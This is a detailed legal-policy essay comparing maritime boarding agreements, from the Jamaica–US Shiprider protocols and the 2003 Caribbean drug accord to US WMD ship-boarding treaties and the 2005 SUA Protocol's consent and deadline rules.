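Jamaica and the United States amended their agreement in February 2004. Our Today's *Jamaica, US close to finalising improved Shiprider Agreement protocols* (2021) lists several features of the amended arrangement. Coast Guard teams working from certain third countries' ships may board suspect vessels in Jamaican waters, and the two countries have rules for exercising jurisdiction in each other's contiguous zones. Neither country may use force against civil aircraft in flight. The 2004 protocol probably added these three features. The article does not date them individually, but none appears in the Barbados agreement, which was signed a few weeks after Jamaica's original text.

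Vasciannie, a Jamaican professor of international law, writes that after the protocol a Jamaican shiprider may authorize searches of foreign ships only in Jamaica's internal and archipelagic waters, territorial sea and contiguous zone. For Jamaican ships, the shiprider's authority extends to the exclusive economic zone and the high seas. The shiprider therefore has to establish both the suspect ship's flag and its position before authorizing a search.

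The next change concerned prosecution. The 1998 statute allowed the national security minister to waive Jamaica's jurisdiction over a Jamaican ship and its contents. In January 2016, the Senate voted nine to eight to pass a government bill extending that power to Jamaican citizens caught on the high seas (Luton, 2016). K.D. Knight, the minister who had presented the original agreement to the public in 1998, opposed the bill in the earlier debate.

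Critics said that the bill allowed extradition without an extradition hearing. The Jamaica Observer commentary conceded that this had "some merit" but supported the bill because it would let one court try a crew of mixed nationality together instead of waiting years for its Jamaican members. It also compared the minister to the shiprider, since in both cases a Jamaican official decides. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a shiprider's permission leads to a search, which may end in an hour if nothing is found, while a minister's waiver can send a citizen to a foreign prison.

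The United States soon asked for such a waiver. In 2017, five Jamaican fishermen waited on the US cutter Confidence while their government considered whether to let the Americans prosecute them. In *Jamaica taken for a ride?*, the attorney Samuels (2019) used the episode to attack the agreement. Jamaica granted the request, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Foreign Trade. The ministry learned from the media that the men had later sued the United States.

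In October 2020 the US Coast Guard intercepted the Lady Lawla, a Jamaican-registered vessel with four Jamaican men aboard. The American case was later dismissed, but the United States did not tell Jamaica. Kamina Johnson Smith, the foreign minister, protested that the agreement required the United States to pass on such information, and the Americans apologized, as Caribbean National Weekly reported. The two governments then negotiated new operating procedures.

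The new procedures took effect on 16 June 2021, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Jamaica, US implement changes to Shiprider Agreement* (2021). Johnson Smith had said that their main purpose was to improve the flow of information at critical stages, partly so that Jamaica could better protect citizens stopped at sea. The Lady Lawla affair had shown the need for this, because Jamaica was not informed about how the operation ended, even though it had negotiated hard for control over how such operations began.

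But the government refused to publish the procedures. *Come clean on Shiprider, says Samuels* (Mundle, 2021) reports that Samuels demanded disclosure, citing the "bad track record" of the United States with Jamaican seafarers. There may be good reasons to keep patrol methods or contact details secret, but there seems to be less reason to keep a detained fisherman from knowing when the Americans must notify his government of his detention.

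### The regional agreement

The regional accord that CARICOM leaders discussed in 1996 was concluded in San José, Costa Rica, on 10 April 2003. It covers drug trafficking by sea and air in the Caribbean, the Gulf of Mexico and part of the western Atlantic, and has been in force since September 2008. The Dutch treaty gazette, Tractatenblad, published the English text in *Verdrag inzake samenwerking bij de bestrijding van sluikhandel in verdovende middelen* (2003).

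The negotiators let each state choose its own rule, leaving the old argument about permission unsettled. Article 12 covers foreign patrols that follow a suspect ship into a member's waters. The member can require authorization from its named authority, or accept notice alone when it has no officer or vessel immediately available. A member that files no choice keeps the right to authorize each entry.

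Article 16 gives each member three options for the boarding of its ships beyond the territorial sea. The member can require express authorization, or it can agree that authorization is deemed granted if it doesn't answer within four hours. If it does neither, the agreement itself gives standing authorization to board and search. The 2005 SUA Protocol on crimes against shipping has a comparable opt-in.

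A state that makes no choice therefore gets the most restrictive rule in its own waters and the most permissive one for its ships on the high seas. The timing in Article 16 also favours openness. A member may switch to the four-hour rule at any time, but the text provides for choosing express consent only when a state signs or joins. A government that forgets to do so then appears to have no later opportunity unless it leaves the agreement.

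The Dutch government treaty database's *Agreement concerning co-operation in suppressing illicit maritime and air trafficking* listed 11 parties in February 2025. Their declarations produce these rules:

| Parties | Entry into their waters | Boarding their ships on the high seas |
|---|---|---|
| Belize, Guatemala | Express authorization | Express authorization |
| France, Netherlands, United States | Express authorization | Deemed authorization after four hours |
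| Costa Rica, Dominican Republic, Honduras, Nicaragua, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago | Express authorization, by default | Standing authorization, by default |

None of the 11 states chose to let foreign patrols enter its waters merely by giving notice. The United States had obtained advance permission to enter the waters of Antigua and Guyana, but its own declaration requires foreign patrols to get authorization from the Coast Guard commander in Miami before they enter US waters in the Caribbean. This rather supports the Caribbean negotiators' demand for reciprocity.

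The six parties with standing authorization may not all have chosen it deliberately. Nicaragua entered a reservation that its constitution does not allow it to delegate police powers to foreign officers. Yet the database lists no notice from Nicaragua under Article 16, so on a literal reading foreign officers may board and search Nicaraguan ships on the high seas without asking Nicaragua. Guatemala's declaration refuses advance authorization "under paragraphs 2 and 3", although paragraph 2 is the one that requires express consent. The intention is clear enough, but the faulty citation could confuse a boarding officer.

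The four-hour rule fixes one weakness in Guatemala's bilateral agreement with the United States, which leaves the effect of a holding reply uncertain. Under the regional text, a search is authorized if the flag state doesn't answer within four hours, or if it answers but can neither confirm nor deny the ship's nationality in that time. If the supposed flag state still doesn't clearly claim the ship after hearing what the search found, the United States reserves the right to treat the ship as stateless and apply American law to everyone aboard, so the flag state could lose the chance to prosecute.

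A member's choice under the regional agreement doesn't necessarily control what the United States may do, because bilateral agreements with Washington remain in force. The United States has declared that it will specify which agreement it is using when it makes a request. It can therefore ask Guatemala about a ship under the bilateral agreement, where two hours of silence count as consent, even though Guatemala insists on express consent under the regional one. The regional agreement probably matters more between parties that have no bilateral agreement, as when a French patrol ship wants to board a Honduran freighter. It also helps where a bilateral agreement has fallen out of use. Suriname joined in January 2022, so the United States had a legal basis for boarding Surinamese ships on the high seas three years before the two governments discussed reviving their shiprider agreement.

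Jamaica signed the regional agreement in October 2003, but the database lists no ratification and does not list Barbados. The two governments whose refusal had prompted the idea of a regional accord have stayed outside it and kept the terms they negotiated for themselves.

### Boat strikes and new military agreements

In November 2025, two months into the American strikes on suspected drug boats, Vasciannie asked whether Jamaicans knew all the rules on the use of force that applied to their ships. The published agreement severely restricts shooting, but the 2021 procedures were still secret, and he wondered whether they or some other unpublished arrangement had changed those restrictions. He supports the shiprider agreement as a tool against trafficking, but argues that the government should by now have disclosed the amendments, especially if they concern force in Jamaican waters or against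 Jamaican ships.

The strikes do not depend on the shiprider agreements, which could hardly authorize them. Officers acting under the Jamaican agreement must use the minimum force reasonably necessary and, except for warning shots and self-defence, need the flag state's permission to fire. Destroying a boat from the air because of its suspected cargo does not fit those rules. But if the boat is stateless and on the high seas, these agreements gave no Caribbean government a right to refuse a boarding, so a strike there need not breach any of them, even if it breaks other law.

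US strikes on boats damage a system built on consent indirectly. Barbados and Jamaica bargained over decisions such as whether to board a boat, who holds the crew and where any trial takes place, and a strike leaves none of those decisions to make. Until now, when a contact point told the Coast Guard that a boat wasn't on its register, the answer exposed the crew to a search and perhaps a trial. If US forces used the same answer to select a target, the official who checked the register would have helped to kill the crew. A cautious government might then answer more slowly or share less, which would hinder boardings as well as strikes.

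Caribbean governments still cooperate with Washington, however. Guyana signed an upgraded security memorandum with the United States in August 2026, and Jamaica signed a status-of-forces agreement on 20 August, according to the Caymanian Times article *US and Caribbean States Bolster Security Arrangements*. Both countries take part in the Shield of the Americas, a military and political coalition that President Trump launched in March 2026. The joint US–Jamaican statement presented the status-of-forces agreement as a message to criminal organizations, so it is easy to confuse with a shiprider agreement.

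A status-of-forces agreement sets the terms on which one country's troops may be present in another for agreed activities such as training or joint operations. It typically settles, for example, which country may try a soldier who commits a crime. More than 120 states have one with the United States, and Trinidad and Tobago concluded its own in 2013 (US Department of State, *Defense*, 2013). Such an agreement regulates visiting forces but doesn't normally give them power to search or arrest local people. Unless Jamaica has agreed otherwise, a US crew without a shiprider still has to call the Central Authority before it searches a boat in Jamaican waters.

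## Two-hour consent in agreements on weapons shipments

Between 2004 and 2010 the United States signed eleven agreements on boarding ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. It modelled them on its drug agreements, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Ship Boarding Agreements*. The first, with Liberia, treats two hours of silence as permission to board. Several other partners did not accept that rule, although people often describe the agreements as if all of them had.

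### The So San and the initiative that followed

On 9 December 2002 the Spanish frigate Navarra stopped the freighter So San in the Arabian Sea after a tip from American intelligence. Under sacks of cement, the boarding party found 15 short-range ballistic missiles from North Korea and 23 containers of nitric acid, an oxidizer for rocket engines (Ahlström 2005, *The Proliferation Security Initiative*). The missiles were bound for Yemen.

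Accounts of the ship's nationality conflict. Ahlström writes that it was registered in Cambodia but that sources disagree about whether it was flying the Cambodian flag. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) calls it a North Korean-flagged ship and says the boarding was legal because North Korea's register contained no ship of that name. Spain and the United States had no legal basis for seizing the cargo, so they let the ship go after Yemen claimed the missiles and reportedly promised not to pass them on or buy more from North Korea.

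President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in Kraków on 31 May 2003, partly in response to this episode. Ten other countries joined the United States at the start, and *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, a reference page by the American non-profit NTI, lists 112 members. The initiative has no treaty, secretariat or permanent staff. Its members endorse a statement of principles, promising to "seriously consider providing consent" when another state asks to board one of their ships. This falls well short of consenting in advance.

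The United States also went to the UN Security Council, where its early drafts of Resolution 1540 called on states to interdict weapons shipments if necessary. China objected, and the version passed in April 2004 calls only for "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking". The United States therefore had to negotiate with flag states one at a time to get firm advance permission.

The first agreements were with Panama and Liberia, the most important flags. Many owners register their ships in a foreign country, under what is known as a flag of convenience, to save on taxes and wages or to avoid regulation. Boese's *Proliferation Security Initiative Advances* reports that Panama had nearly 5,000 ships on its register in 2004 and Liberia had about 1,500. A government that reached agreements with both could therefore cover a large part of world shipping without approaching the countries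 where the owners live.

A Congressional Research Service briefing supports this choice with a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that flag-of-convenience ships carried over 70 percent of reported sea transfers of destabilizing military equipment, dual-use goods and narcotics over two decades. The same briefing says that more than 70 percent of all commercial ships fly a flag other than that of their owner's country. The figures measure slightly different things, but they give little reason to think that flag-of-convenience ships carry more than their share of dangerous cargo. They do show that a boarding scheme that excluded these ships would miss most of that cargo.

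### The agreement with Liberia

Liberia and the United States signed their agreement in Washington on 11 February 2004. It is reciprocal, so Liberia could in principle ask to board an American ship. The United States' agreement with Mongolia, signed in 2007, has the same two-hour rule and the same structure. The State Department published it as *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Mongolia* (2007) and gave the other agreements matching titles.

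Suppose the crew of a US warship in the Indian Ocean think a Liberian freighter is carrying centrifuge parts for a secret uranium plant. They need reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is transporting nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapons, the means to deliver them, or related materials, and that the shipment is going to or from a state or group "of proliferation concern". The recipient matters a lot because the same metal tubes might be harmless in another factory. The ship must also be in commercial or private use, so the agreements don't cover government transport, which leaves a large gap when the smuggler is a state.

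The Americans then send a request explaining why they suspect the ship. The agreement with Mongolia requires much the same details as Guatemala's drug agreement, plus the ship's origin and destination if available. The Americans can make the request by telephone if they confirm it in writing as soon as possible.

The flag state then has the same choices as Guatemala has under its drug agreement, and the same two hours to respond. If it doesn't respond in time, it is deemed to have authorized the Americans to search the ship, inspect its papers and question the people on board.

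If the team finds evidence of a weapons shipment, it may hold the ship, cargo and crew until the flag state sends instructions. This step was missing in the So San case. As in the drug agreements, the flag state has the primary right to exercise jurisdiction and can waive it, but prosecution still requires a law that makes the shipment illegal. An agreement with the So San's flag state would have given the boarding party a government to ask about detaining the missiles, but would not by itself have made carrying them a crime.

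A search can be expensive for an innocent owner, especially if officers have to open hundreds of containers at sea. The Mongolian agreement requires the boarding state to make reasonable efforts to avoid undue delay. Its terms on claims resemble those in the Barbados drug agreement and have the same weakness, which is that the owner has no independent body to turn to.

Liberia may offer the same boarding rights to third states. Under the equivalent clause in the Mongolian agreement, a third state acquires the rights by notifying Mongolia that it will comply with the conditions, once the two have agreed on contact points. Either state can end the arrangement by written notice, effective the same day. A flag state can therefore extend the rights to a country such as Japan without negotiating a new treaty. It can also withdraw them from that country faster than from the United States, because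 ending the main agreement takes a year's notice in Liberia's case and six months' in Mongolia's.

### A company that answers for Liberia

A request about a Liberian ship goes to the Liberian International Ship & Corporate Registry (LISCR), a private company headquartered in the United States. LISCR manages the country's register and gives or refuses consent "as agent for Liberia", according to MarineLink, a shipping news site. LISCR representatives also helped State Department officials draft the agreement.

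There is a good practical case for this, because the urgent question in the first two hours is whether a particular ship is on the register, and the people who keep the register can answer it fastest. Liberia had a transitional government in early 2004, after years of civil war, and may well have struggled to keep an official with the authority to decide on duty all night.

Consenting to a search of a ship is an act of state, but a registry has commercial interests in the outcome. Shipowners pay its fees and can take their ships elsewhere, which gives it a reason to protect them. It also needs to stay on good terms with Washington, since Liberian ships carry more cargo to American ports than those of any other foreign flag except Panama's. MarineLink's account comes largely from the registry itself. In it, Yoram Cohen, then LISCR's chief executive, both comments on the treaty and advertises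 the flag by saying that "our ships can feel more secure under the US security umbrella".

The two-hour rule makes the company's role more important, because a mistake by its staff can count as Liberia's consent. If an employee overlooks an email for two hours, the Americans may board the ship even if nobody in Liberia's government has heard of it.

Other partners named public officials to answer requests. Mongolia chose the head of its intelligence agency. Under the U.S. Department of State's text for Cyprus (2005), requests go to the foreign ministry, and urgent oral requests go to the minister, the ministry's permanent secretary or the Cypriot ambassador in Washington. A minister can weigh the politics of a boarding better than a registry clerk can, but is probably harder to reach at night.

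### Eleven agreements, several rules

The Congressional Research Service says that the agreements "typically allow two hours" to deny a boarding. That is a fair summary of the best-known ones, but the agreements differ widely in the time they allow and in what happens if a state does not reply. In this table, the terms for Liberia, Panama and Malta come from press accounts, and the others come from the treaty texts. A dash marks an unverified term.

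| Partner | Signed | Time to respond | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | February 2004 | Two hours | Consent |
| Panama | May 2004 | Two hours | Consent |
| Marshall Islands | August 2004 | Four hours from acknowledging the request | Consent |
| Croatia | June 2005 | Four hours from receiving a written request | Refusal |
| Cyprus | July 2005 | — | — |
| Belize | August 2005 | Two hours from acknowledging the request | Consent in stages, if a further attempt at contact fails |
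| Malta | 2007 | — | Refusal |
| Mongolia | October 2007 | Two hours from receiving the request | Consent |
| Bahamas | August 2008 | Two hours from the request, to confirm or deny nationality | No stated effect |
| Antigua and Barbuda | April 2010 | — | — |
| St Vincent and the Grenadines | 2010 | — | — |

Panama's agreement amends a 2002 arrangement on maritime policing to cover weapons shipments as well. It also lets Panama extend the boarding rights to third states, as Liberia can (U.S. Department of State, 2004). *U.S., Panama Agree on Boarding Rules for Ships Suspected of Carrying WMD* (Arms Control Association) is the source for Panama's two-hour rule.

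A four-hour deadline can rule out a boarding that a two-hour deadline would allow. A freighter doing 15 knots, 50 nautical miles from the nearest territorial sea, will reach it in three hours and twenty minutes. A two-hour deadline leaves the Americans 80 minutes to board the ship, but by the end of a four-hour deadline it is already in another state's waters, where the flag state's permission is no longer enough. The SUA Protocol of 2005 also sets a four-hour deadline, for states that opt in.

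The event that starts the time limit may matter even more. Under the Mongolian text, time runs from receipt of the request, so an email that nobody opens arguably starts it. Under the U.S. Department of State's text for the Marshall Islands (2004), time runs from when the flag state acknowledges the request. The flag state must do so immediately, but if nobody is there to respond, on a literal reading the four hours never begin. Deemed authorization would then be available if an official acknowledged the request and failed to follow up, but not if the office were empty, when it seems most useful.

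The agreement with Belize (U.S. Department of State, 2005) is more careful, giving Belize's coast guard up to two hours to acknowledge a request and another two to answer. If no answer arrives, the Americans must contact Belize again to find out why. They may board only if they can't reach anyone, and at first only to check the ship's papers. If the papers satisfy them that the ship is Belizean, they are deemed authorized to question the crew and search the ship. Belize may also ask for more information or more time, but the text sets no limit on the extra time and doesn't require the Americans to grant it.

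Croatia rejected deemed authorization. Under the U.S. Department of State's text for Croatia (2005), the United States may not board without "express written authorization", unless some other rule of international law allows it. If Croatia misses its deadline, the United States has grounds for complaint but still no permission to board. Croatia may also ask whether the information behind a request is reliable enough. It kept passenger ferries between Adriatic ports out of the agreement unless both sides agree otherwise in a particular case. Malta seems to have insisted on express consent too. Vella (2007), in *War on terror spreads to Malta's global shipping fleet*, reported before ratification that any boarding would depend on the government's consent.

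The Bahamas must confirm or deny a ship's nationality within two hours, but only has to make its best efforts to answer the request for permission quickly. The U.S. Department of State's text for the Bahamas (2008) does not say what happens if no answer arrives, so silence presumably leaves the Americans without permission. The Bahamas also obtained the clearest protection for owners. The state that asked for the boarding must provide "effective recourse" for loss if its suspicions prove unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify them. The State Department still listed the agreement as not in force in February 2011.

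Silence may also authorize a search without authorizing the ship's detention. The Mongolian agreement has a separate clause allowing officers to detain a ship once they find evidence. The Marshall Islands agreement has no such clause, and its deemed authorization covers only checking papers, asking questions and searching. On Barnes's narrow reading, a team that boarded after four hours of silence and found a nuclear component would have to ask again before detaining the ship. The officers would be unlikely to hand the component back while they waited, but the owner could argue that they had no authority to keep it.

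The agreements do not cover some ships registered in countries that signed them. An owner can rent out a ship without a crew (a bareboat charter), and the company renting it may then register it temporarily in a second country. The agreements with Belize, the Bahamas, Cyprus and the Marshall Islands exclude such ships while the second country is not a party to the agreement. A careful smuggler could use that exception, although the extra paperwork might attract attention.

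### How far states have used them

There seems to be no public record of any boarding or refusal under the eleven agreements. In 2009 a newspaper asked the Maltese armed forces how many requests the United States had made, and a spokesperson replied that this was "confidential information shared by the two States" (MaltaToday, *AFM withholds US ship-boarding information*, 2009). A total would not have identified a ship or an intelligence source, so it is hard to see a reason to withhold it, unless the number was embarrassingly small.

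US officials were more willing to talk about the initiative as a whole. Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, credited it with 11 interdictions in the nine months before its second anniversary. Robert Joseph, an under secretary of state, said in July 2006 that it had helped to stop more than 30 shipments. These figures are weak evidence about the boarding agreements, because an interdiction can be a customs seizure in port or a blocked export licence. Joseph's examples were exports to Iran's missile and nuclear programmes.

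The best-known success credited to the Proliferation Security Initiative did not depend on a boarding agreement. In October 2003, four months before Liberia signed its agreement, the BBC China was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The United States reportedly asked the ship's German owner to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where inspectors found the parts. Some dispute that this was an operation of the initiative. The case suggests that calling a cooperative shipping company can be quicker than any treaty procedure, and can bring the ship to a port where a search is safer and more thorough.

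In 2010 Richard Olson, a US ambassador, counted over 38 exercises involving 70 countries, according to EDAM, a Turkish think tank. Exercises can reveal a wrong telephone number or a boarding team that doesn't know the rules on force, but they can't show how a flag state would respond if the shipowner was important and the evidence was weak.

Critics have complained since the early years that nobody can measure the initiative's results, and the Congressional Research Service largely agrees. Governments keep many interdictions secret, and some of the known ones might have happened without the initiative. A rise in the total could come from better intelligence or from more smuggling. In 2006 GAO recommended that the Defense and State Departments develop indicators of success.

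Supporters reply that the number of boardings is a poor measure of whether an agreement works. An agreement may discourage shippers from accepting suspicious cargo, leaving nothing to board. It may also lead the flag state to consent sooner, before the deadline expires. The rule on silence could encourage this even if it is never used, since a government that wants to decide for itself has to answer in time.

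The texts of the agreements give some support to the claim about speed. Without an agreement, a naval officer might not know which ministry to call or what evidence it would want. The agreements name an authority, require contact points that can respond at any time and list what a request must contain. The Cypriot agreement also includes model forms. The U.S. Department of State said the procedures in the Belize agreement would "expedite requests", which is plausible, but nobody had yet used that treaty. Response times before and after an agreement would be much better evidence. The heavy use of the drug agreements offers indirect support, because they rely on similar procedures. However, officials who regularly handle drug cases get practice that a weapons contact point may never have.

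The evidence for deterrence is weaker. It consists mostly of statements by people who had just signed an agreement, such as the Panamanian minister who said that his country's agreement "sends a clear message" to traffickers. A shipper could respond by changing flags, which the Congressional Research Service says is easy under many flags of convenience. The agreements with Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands limited this option by covering a large part of the market. After the Marshall Islands signed, the State Department claimed in *U.S., Marshall Islands Sign Non-Proliferation Shipboarding Agreement* (2004) that more than half of the world's commercial fleet was now subject to such procedures. But that figure included the fleets of other members of the initiative, most of which had promised only to consider a request. If the agreements deter smugglers, suspicious ships should have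 moved from registers that signed to registers that did not, which a study of reflagging after 2004 could test.

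## The four-hour rule in the 2005 SUA Protocol

The 2005 SUA Protocol, which amends a 1988 treaty on the "suppression of unlawful acts" against shipping, includes a boarding procedure that many states could join at once. A conference in London adopted the protocol while the United States was still negotiating agreements on weapons shipments with one flag state at a time.

By default, Article 8bis, paragraph 5, of the *2005 Protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2005) forbids the acting state to board a ship "without the express authorization of the flag State". If the flag state doesn't answer, the acting state has no permission. Some accounts wrongly claim that the protocol lets a foreign navy board any member's ship after four hours of silence.

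A flag state can relax this rule for its own ships by notifying the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. If it files a notification under paragraph 5(d), it is deemed to give authorization when it does not respond within four hours. If it files one under paragraph 5(e), it gives standing authorization to board and search. A state can file either notification when it joins or later, and can withdraw it at any time with no notice period. By contrast, leaving the US agreement with Liberia takes a year.

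Under the SUA Protocol, a government that files nothing keeps full control over the boarding of its ships. The 2003 Caribbean drug agreement has the opposite default, under which a government that files nothing gives standing authorization to board its ships on the high seas.

### Which crimes justify a request

The 1988 convention was a response to the hijacking of the Achille Lauro, an Italian cruise ship, in October 1985. The law of the sea defines piracy as an attack for private ends, normally by one ship on another. The hijackers had political aims and had boarded as passengers, so it was doubtful whether they were pirates. The convention made such attacks crimes whatever the motive, and obliged each member to prosecute or extradite any suspect found on its territory. Beckman (2026) points out in a lecture, *International Crimes Conventions and the Safety and Security of Maritime Navigation*,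 that the convention gave states no new right to stop foreign ships.

The 2005 protocol added the boarding procedure and made it an offence to use a ship as a weapon of terror, to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of making them, or to carry a fugitive terrorist in order to help him escape. Officers can request a boarding if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship, or a person on it, has been involved in one of these offences or is about to be.

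Many of the offences depend on what somebody knows or intends. Carrying equipment that would help build a chemical weapon is a crime only if the carrier intends that use. A navy that suspects a freighter of carrying such equipment therefore needs some evidence of the carrier's intent as well as evidence that the equipment is on board. Nuclear trade that complies with the Non-Proliferation Treaty is exempt.

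The protocol also gives the crew some protection. It defines "transport" as initiating, arranging or controlling the movement of the cargo. According to the State Department's analysis in the U.S. Senate's *Protocols of 2005 to the Convention Concerning Safety of Maritime Navigation* (2007), a sailor who merely knows about an illegal shipment commits no crime by being on board.

These definitions would have limited the protocol's usefulness in the So San affair. The fifteen ballistic missiles bound for Yemen would have counted only if someone could show that they were meant to deliver a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The convention also exempts the official activities of a state's armed forces where other international law governs those activities. The United States reads this exemption to include civilians who work under those forces' command. A shipment from one army to another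 might therefore fall outside the protocol.

### From suspicion to boarding

Suppose a French frigate in the Indian Ocean suspects that a Greek freighter is carrying material for a chemical weapon. France and Greece are both parties to the protocol. Assume for now that Greece has filed neither notification.

The frigate's officers first check the freighter's position, which must be outside every state's territorial sea but can be in a zone where a coastal state controls the fishing. They then ask Greece to confirm that the ship is Greek, giving much the same details as in a request under the US agreement with Mongolia. Greece must acknowledge the request immediately, whether it is written or oral.

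If Greece confirms the ship's nationality, France must then ask Greece for permission to board and search. Greece has the same four choices that Guatemala has under its drug agreement: it can authorize the boarding, with or without conditions; carry it out itself; join it; or refuse.

Greece has to respond "as expeditiously as possible", but it has no deadline in hours and faces no penalty for refusing. If Greece doesn't respond, the frigate can follow the freighter and keep calling, but Article 8bis gives it no right to board.

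Paragraph 3 requires states to consider whether they could act more safely at the next port than by boarding at sea, where searching cargo is dangerous. The diversion of the BBC China to Taranto in 2003 is an example of this approach.

Within a month of joining, each member must name an authority to receive requests, and the IMO then has a month to pass the details on to the other members. The State Department expected the American authority to be the head of the Coast Guard, acting through an operations centre with immediate access to national ship registers. The centre should therefore be able to answer questions about a ship's nationality in minutes. This arrangement also makes a public official responsible for the answer, whereas Liberia gave the equivalent job to a private registry company.

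### When the four hours begin

Suppose Greece has accepted the four-hour rule. The frigate calls at 01:00, and a Greek official acknowledges the request at 01:10. If France has heard nothing more by 05:10, its officers may board.

The four hours run from the acknowledgement, and only if the request was about nationality. This wording produces some odd results.

| What the flag state does | If it has filed no notification | If it has accepted the four-hour rule |
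|---|---|---|
| Never acknowledges the nationality request | No boarding | Probably no boarding, because the four hours never begin |
| Acknowledges it, then stays silent for four hours | No boarding | Boarding, search and questioning |
| Replies within four hours that it is still checking | No boarding | Unclear |
| Confirms nationality, then ignores the request for permission | No boarding | Probably no boarding |
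| Refuses permission | No boarding | No boarding |

The first row has the same gap as the US agreement with the Marshall Islands: the four hours may not start if nobody is in the office to acknowledge the request. Paragraph 2 requires an immediate acknowledgement but contains no fallback if none comes. France could argue that the four hours should run from when Greece ought to have acknowledged the request, since a state shouldn't gain from its own breach. The argument is reasonable, but a cautious naval lawyer probably wouldn't rely on it.

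If the argument failed, the boarding would be unlawful and France would have to pay for any damage. Barnes's view that permissions to board should be read narrowly also suggests that the boarding would be unlawful.

Starting the four hours at the acknowledgement makes sense because it proves that the request arrived. A flag state can't lose its right to decide just because an email went to an old address. But an automatic reply might also count as an acknowledgement, which would start the four hours before anyone had read the request. The second attempt at contact that the US agreement with Belize requires would guard against that.

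Paragraph 5(d) applies when there is "no response" to the question about nationality. In the fourth row, Greece promptly replies that the ship is Greek and then ignores the request for permission. Because Greece has responded, the default rule seems to apply again. A government could therefore delay without refusing by truthfully confirming the ship's nationality and leaving the request unanswered.

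A holding reply might also work, because the SUA Protocol has no clause on such replies, unlike the Caribbean drug agreement. If Greece instead denies that the freighter is Greek, the ship may be stateless, and France can use the ordinary right of visit, which the protocol does not change.

Standing authorization under paragraph 5(e) avoids most of these difficulties, since permission doesn't depend on any reply. The procedure still begins with a request to confirm nationality, so a careful officer would make that request before boarding. It is less clear whether a state that has filed this notification can refuse a particular boarding, or must first withdraw the notification for all its ships.

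### Permission to search but not to detain

Both kinds of advance consent allow officers to board the ship, search it, its cargo and the people on board, and question those people. Neither authorizes detention "or any other enforcement action", as the State Department's analysis in the U.S. Senate document makes explicit. Under paragraph 6, the flag state "may authorize" the acting state to detain the ship, cargo and people once a search has produced evidence, but this requires a new decision.

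Suppose the French officers board after four hours without a reply from Greece and find drums of a nerve agent ingredient, along with papers showing what the buyer plans to do with it. They must promptly tell Greece and ask for permission to hold the ship. If the Greek office still doesn't reply, the Protocol has no second deadline after which they may hold the ship without permission. By contrast, the US agreement with Mongolia lets the boarding team hold a ship until instructions arrive.

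Paragraph 7 allows further measures without the flag state's permission when necessary "to relieve imminent danger to the lives of persons", so the French officers could deal with a leaking drum or a bomb. They could also use powers from another agreement, if France and Greece had one. Otherwise the frigate could follow the freighter to port. If the port state were a party to the convention, it would have to take steps against suspects on its territory and either extradite them or submit the case to its prosecutors.

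The same limit applies if the officers find something else, such as cocaine in a container they opened to look for chemicals. They must report the discovery to the flag state, but they can seize the drugs only with authority from the flag state or a different treaty.

Greece keeps the right to prosecute after any boarding, however the permission came about. It can consent to a trial in another state, but only if that state has its own jurisdiction over the offence, for example because a suspect is one of its nationals.

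### Force, safeguards and compensation

Officers must avoid force except to protect themselves and the people on board, or when somebody obstructs them. Even then, they may use only the minimum force necessary and reasonable. According to the State Department, the negotiators took this wording from the 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement. This rule is looser than the one in the Barbados drug agreement because officers don't need separate permission to fire.

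A flag state could add such a requirement as a condition of its consent, but only if it answers the request within four hours. If it doesn't, it can no longer refuse that boarding or set conditions for it.

The other safeguards are unusually detailed. The boarding team must arrive in a warship, a military aircraft or a clearly marked government craft, and its members must show the captain government-issued identification. They must respect the human rights of everyone on board, take account of the safety of the ship and cargo, and make reasonable efforts to avoid undue delay. Anyone who may face prosecution has a right to fair treatment wherever the ship is. Beckman considers these protections far more extensive than those in the earlier drug and weapons agreements, and recommends the article as a model for regional treaties.

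The compensation rule is also stronger. A state that boards a ship is liable for damage, harm or loss if its suspicions prove unfounded, even if they were reasonable, and the ship did nothing to justify the boarding. If French officers spend two days opening containers and find only dairy pumps, France owes the owner for the loss it caused. France is separately liable if its officers act unlawfully or go further than the available information justified.

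A flag state does not become liable merely by authorizing a boarding. That removes one reason for a nervous official to refuse.

The convention is weak on how an owner collects compensation. States must provide "effective recourse", but the State Department reads this as leaving the method to each government, without requiring a particular court or remedy. In the United States, the Navy and the Coast Guard decide claims themselves through administrative procedures. The convention allows one state to take another to arbitration, and then to the International Court of Justice if they can't agree on how to arbitrate, but France and the United States have both declared that this clause doesn't bind them. If France rejected the claim over the pumps, Greece could complain but could not force France into arbitration under the convention.

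### How the negotiators reached an opt-in

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the IMO's assembly called for a review of its treaties on maritime terrorism, and the United States proposed a new protocol. Beckman recalls speculation that the United States wanted a right to board ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction without the flag state's consent. A treaty could have created such a right among its members. The IMO's legal committee took more than three years to agree on a text.

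In September 2004, the International Chamber of Shipping, the International Shipping Federation and the International Confederation of Free Trade Unions commented jointly on a draft (ICS, ISF and ICFTU, *Comments on draft article 8bis*, 2004). The shipowners and unions insisted that the flag state expressly authorize every boarding, either ship by ship or through a bilateral agreement. They therefore did not object in principle to advance consent, provided that the flag state chose its partner.

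The organizations' main practical worry was that, with piracy increasing, a captain who saw armed strangers approaching might try to evade a lawful boarding party. They wanted the navy to warn the ship first and give the captain "sufficient time to verify" the permission with the flag state. A call would also alert the flag state that its ship might need diplomatic help.

The organizations got part of what they asked for. The final text requires the boarding state to tell the captain it intends to board, and to let the captain contact the owner and the flag state "at the earliest opportunity". It doesn't require the officers to wait for an answer. The adopted article also contains the limit on force that the organizations preferred, and omits a bracketed sentence in their paper that would have let officers delay a captain's call to the owner. Other delegations were pressing some of the same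 points, so these results may not be due to the paper.

The captain's call is least reliable under the four-hour rule, because a flag state office that did not answer a navy within four hours may well not answer a captain either. But an owner who hears about the request early can telephone people in the government and get somebody to answer before the time runs out.

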